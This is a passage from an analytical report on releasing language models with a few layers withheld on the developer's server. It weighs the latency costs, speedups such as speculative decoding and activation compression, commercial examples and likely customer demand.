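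Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AceSpec*, measured larger split models over a simulated internet connection. A small embedded computer ran the first layers, and a server with four A100 cards ran the rest. The split models ran at 0.51 to 0.66 times the speed of the same models running entirely on the server. A split Qwen model with 32 billion parameters generated about 7 tokens per second, and a split Llama model with 70 billion generated between 3.5 and 4.5. The unsplit Llama model generated only 6.9 tokens per second on this server, so the ratio is a better measure of how much splitting slows a model than the absolute speed is.

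### Guessing several tokens per trip

Speculative decoding adds more than one token per round trip. A fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France" and the guesses are "is", "Paris" and "and". If the model would have put a full stop after "Paris", it keeps the first two guesses and adds the full stop, so the user gets three tokens in one round trip.

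Cunningham used a version called lookahead decoding, which needs no second model. It collects short token sequences that come up while the model is working and tries them as guesses. On average, it added about 1.2 tokens per trip. At its best setting, it raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second for the 7B model and from 8.0 to 8.7 for the 12B model. The gain depended heavily on the kind of text. The table shows results for a slightly different setting, with two prompts per kind.

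| Kind of text | Mistral 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 27% faster | 30% faster |
| Conversation | 6% faster | No change |
| Structured text | 4% slower | 1% slower |
| Creative writing | 1% slower | 9% slower |

Code contains many predictable sequences, such as closing brackets and standard function names. Guessing can slow down other text because the machines have to process 9 to 17 positions in each step instead of one. Cunningham found that guessing increases speed only above about 1.15 to 1.20 tokens per trip. The model always picked its most likely token in these tests, and tokens would be harder to guess if it picked more randomly.

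A separate small model can make better guesses. In *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) added between three and four tokens per round in most tests, and made a model up to 2.59 times as fast on maths problems. They ran the tests on a fast cluster, not over the internet. At four tokens per trip and an 80-millisecond round trip, the formula gives an upper limit of about 33 tokens per second, before counting the time for guessing and checking. Their method also accepts some guesses that the full model would have rejected, if the token seems unimportant. A developer would have to check that this doesn't weaken the model's safeguards.

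Competitors can also use speculative decoding. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that if the model accepts 80% of guesses, an ordinary provider can produce 66% more tokens per second from Llama 3 70B, and twice as many from Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token. The paper concludes that providers without speculative decoding find it hard to compete on price or speed. A split model has more to gain because each correct guess also saves a round trip, but the services it has to catch up with are getting faster too.

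Zhang and colleagues got the most impressive result over a slow network by keeping the entire large model on the server and putting a small guessing model on the user's machine. While the server checks one set of guesses, the user's machine prepares continuations for the places where the server might reject a guess. This made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model run up to 3.52 times as fast as on the server without guesses. It worked about equally well at 50 kilobits per second, because the user's machine sends tokens rather than activations. The system is essentially an API with a helper program, and users receive none of the large model's layers.

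Users of a split model could guess upcoming words with the public layers and a rough substitute for the private ones. The better the substitute, the faster the model would run, but the less the user would need the server. A developer could treat a sudden rise in one customer's rate of correct guesses as a reason to investigate, though a high rate would not prove that someone had copied the private layers, since even a weak model can guess easy words.

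### Sending less, over shorter distances

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, a system that spreads a model's layers over several machines on the internet. BloomBee compresses activations without losing any information. Each number takes up two bytes, and the first byte, which holds the number's sign and rough size, is much more repetitive than the second. BloomBee separates the first bytes from the second bytes so that a standard compression program can find the repetition.

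In tests with a 30-billion-parameter Llama model handling 32 requests at once, compressing activations shrank each message by a quarter. This let the system produce 18.4% more tokens per second over a connection of 20 megabits per second, but brought no benefit at 500. For a single user, the same compression would save less than a millisecond per token in each direction. It would help most with long prompts, cutting about 8 seconds from a 33-second upload.

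*FourierCompress* (2025) points out that some layers' activations compress far better than others'. The choice of boundary therefore affects how much data crosses it. But a developer that chose the boundary to reduce this data could end up withholding layers that are easy to rebuild.

BloomBee gained more from keeping its machines busy. It divided the 32 requests into two groups, so that one group's activations could travel while the machines worked on the other. This raised the total speed by 39.5% at 20 megabits per second, and by 76.3% when combined with compression. A business processing thousands of documents could use this method, but it doesn't help one person waiting for one reply. Even with these improvements, the system produced 67 tokens per second in total, or about two per second for each request.

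Guessing and batching can also interfere with each other. BloomBee sends activations for a whole tree of possible continuations, so its messages become very large when it handles 32 requests at once. Guessing was worthwhile only on a 45-gigabit data-centre connection, so the system switched it off on all the slower ones.

#### Fewer crossings and closer servers

A developer can avoid extra round trips by keeping all its private layers next to each other. In BloomBee, moving some stored data out of graphics memory let the model fit on two machines instead of three. This removed one crossing between machines, and the system produced 21.6% more tokens per second at a bandwidth of 20 megabits per second.

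Placing servers near users helps most when computing is fast. Cunningham projects that shortening the round trip from 20 to 5 milliseconds would raise Mistral 7B's speed from about 16 to 21 tokens per second when the system isn't guessing tokens ahead. Djuhera, Koch and Binotto (2025), in *Joint Partitioning and Placement of Foundation Models for Real-Time Edge AI*, propose moving layers between nearby machines as conditions change. They expect this to reduce the delay on a 20-megabit connection from 500 to 200 milliseconds, but they derived these figures from other studies and did not measure them.

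The private layers take up so little space that a developer could cheaply put copies in dozens of cities, though each copy would be another place someone could steal them from. Round trips would be shortest if the developer rented customers space for their public layers in its own data centre. Customers could still modify those layers but would no longer run them on their own machines, and the arrangement would be close to a fine-tuning API.

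### Which uses suffer most

Eight tokens per second is about 360 English words per minute, which is faster than most people read, so a split model could be usable for short conversations.

Professional uses can require faster output. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) lists speed targets for four hospital services that use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The targets are 200 milliseconds per token for sorting patients by urgency, 100 for questions before an appointment, and 50 for both analysis and record-writing. Cunningham's split model, at 120 milliseconds, meets only the first target. With a 20-millisecond round trip, it would meet the first two.

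The hospital also wants analysis and record-writing to start within a second. At 100 megabits per second, the activations for a 2,000-token patient record would take 1.3 seconds to send one way, so the transfer alone would exceed that limit.

Long reasoning is a much bigger problem, because many current models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Ten thousand tokens take about 20 minutes at 8 tokens per second and a little over 4 minutes at 39. RunAnywhere, a start-up, claims in a launch post on Y Combinator's site that it serves the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash at 380 tokens per second, which would produce the same number of tokens in 26 seconds. This isn't a direct comparison because the models are different, but a customer choosing between services would notice the wait. The delay also builds up when a model works as an agent, since it often has to finish one step before starting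 the next.

Casper and colleagues expect efficiency problems to be especially acute for diffusion models too. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine the whole picture over many steps. Each step passes through the entire network. Suppose an image model takes 50 steps and represents the picture as 4,096 patches with 3,072 numbers each. With private layers in the middle, every step sends about 25 MB in each direction. At 100 megabits per second, the transfers alone take more than three minutes, compared with 4 seconds of delay from the 50 round trips. A model that needed only four steps would take about 16 seconds. The methods for guessing tokens do not apply directly, because an image model refines the whole picture at once rather than predicting the next word.

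### What customers would get instead

Customers who find a split model too slow or restrictive have several other options.

| | API | Fine-tuning API | Split model | Rival's downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's hardware | Any computer | Any computer | Enough for most of the model | Enough for the whole model, or a rented server |
| Network delay | Mainly at the start of a reply | Mainly at the start of a reply | At every step | None on the user's own machine |
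| What users can change | Instructions | Weights, within the developer's rules | Public layers | Everything |
| Use without the developer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the developer can read the text | Yes | Yes | Directly, or often by attacking the activations | No, on the user's own machine |

An API also depends on the internet, but it can generate a thousand tokens and stream them without waiting for the user's computer. A split model can therefore be slower than an API even over the same connection.

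The split saves users very little hardware. At two bytes per weight, the 28 public layers of a model like Mistral 7B take about 12 GB, and the four private ones would add less than 2 GB. For a huge model, users would still need almost all of the expensive processors that the full weights require.

The developer saves much more, since it runs only four of the 32 layers. The high cost of cloud computing was one reason Refael and colleagues designed SLIP. But users must run the remaining layers, and they may do so less efficiently. In Cunningham's test, the user's graphics card was busy only 22% of the time. Unlike a single user, a cloud provider can fill such gaps with other customers' requests. A hospital with many simultaneous requests could also keep its hardware busier, so a split would suit a hospital better than an individual.

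Since customers have to supply most of the hardware, they would reasonably expect to pay much less per token than for an API. The developer also has to compete with downloadable models on price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index of ability and cost 60% as much.

### Commercial use so far

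No company appears to sell a large language model with most of its layers on the customer's machine and the rest withheld for safety. The closest product, from the encryption software company Zama, lets a developer keep chosen layers on a server and give customers the others. Zama advertises it as a way to protect intellectual property, check that customers follow their licences and charge for each token. Customers encrypt their activations before sending them, so the server cannot read them.

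In Zama's own test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the server held about 1% of the weights. Each token took 2.5 seconds, compared with 50 milliseconds when the whole model ran on the customer's machine. Encryption caused most of the delay. It turned one token's activations into a 20 MB message, and the reply was 60 MB. Zama expects to make the messages much smaller and to speed up the server with graphics cards.

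The security of this example is also doubtful. The server only multiplies the customer's numbers by its private weights, and the customer can decrypt the result. With about 2,048 suitable inputs, the customer could in principle solve for those weights approximately, which would take less than an hour and a half even at this speed.

Meta's *How an online gifting site is using Llama* (2024) describes a split model in commercial use. Untukmu.AI, an Indonesian company that recommends gifts, runs the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B on customers' devices and the other 31 on its servers. It wanted to avoid collecting customers' personal data, but the full model was too demanding for their devices. The split isn't meant to keep any layers secret, since anyone can download this Llama model. The privacy benefit is limited, because the server generates every token of the reply and the company has the weights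 of the layer on the customer's device.

The Untukmu.AI case shows that a business can find the delay acceptable when replies are short. It gives no evidence that customers would accept the delay to use a model whose developer withholds layers.

### Who might want a split model

A split model would be most attractive if its developer would otherwise offer only an API and no downloadable model was nearly as capable. Researchers could then study most of a leading model's layers, and companies could fine-tune them in ways that an API doesn't allow. The developer could charge for access, which matters because some developers have trouble raising money when they give their weights away (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

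A split is also easier for companies to accept as a temporary stage. A company could buy its hardware, fine-tune the public layers and launch its product while the developer was still assessing the risks. If the developer later published the private layers unchanged, the company could add them and run the same product offline, without the network delay. But the developer could not promise to publish them without giving up the option of stopping the release.

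There is a market for models that run on the customer's premises, and regulated industries seem like obvious buyers. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) cites restrictions on cloud models at JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs, and warnings about privacy law in healthcare. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* cites an estimate that organisations' own sites accounted for 15.9% of global spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025.

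But these customers want to keep their data from the supplier, so locked hardware would suit them better than a split. Fortanix's *How Enterprises Can Deploy Model Builders' Proprietary AI Model On-Premises* promotes an arrangement that exposes neither the customer's data nor the developer's weights. Fortanix sells security products, so it has an interest in this argument, but it identifies the right problem. With locked hardware, customers also wouldn't have to wait for the internet at every token.

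For most other customers, a split model combines the main drawbacks of the alternatives. They have to buy and maintain powerful hardware, as they would for an open-weight model, and still depend on a company that can raise its prices, suffer an outage or close their account. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that companies want open weights for the control they give, including protection if a supplier disappears or changes its terms. Falconer works for a company that sells data software to businesses, but Hedlin likewise says that businesses and researchers value being able to modify a model and run it themselves. A split model gives them some ability to modify it but little ability to run it independently.

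A fine-tuning API would be enough for many customers who only want to adapt a model to their work, and it would require no special hardware. Customers who want full control can use a rival's open-weight model, which may be only a few months behind. If a comparable open-weight model appears four months after the split one, and a company needs two months to fine-tune and test its product, the company gets only two months of advantage.

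Developers could test demand for split release fairly cheaply. For two or three months before publishing a model's weights, a company could offer the model both through a fine-tuning API and as a split release, at prices that reflect its own costs. If even customers who already own suitable hardware chose the API, there would be little reason to build anything more elaborate.
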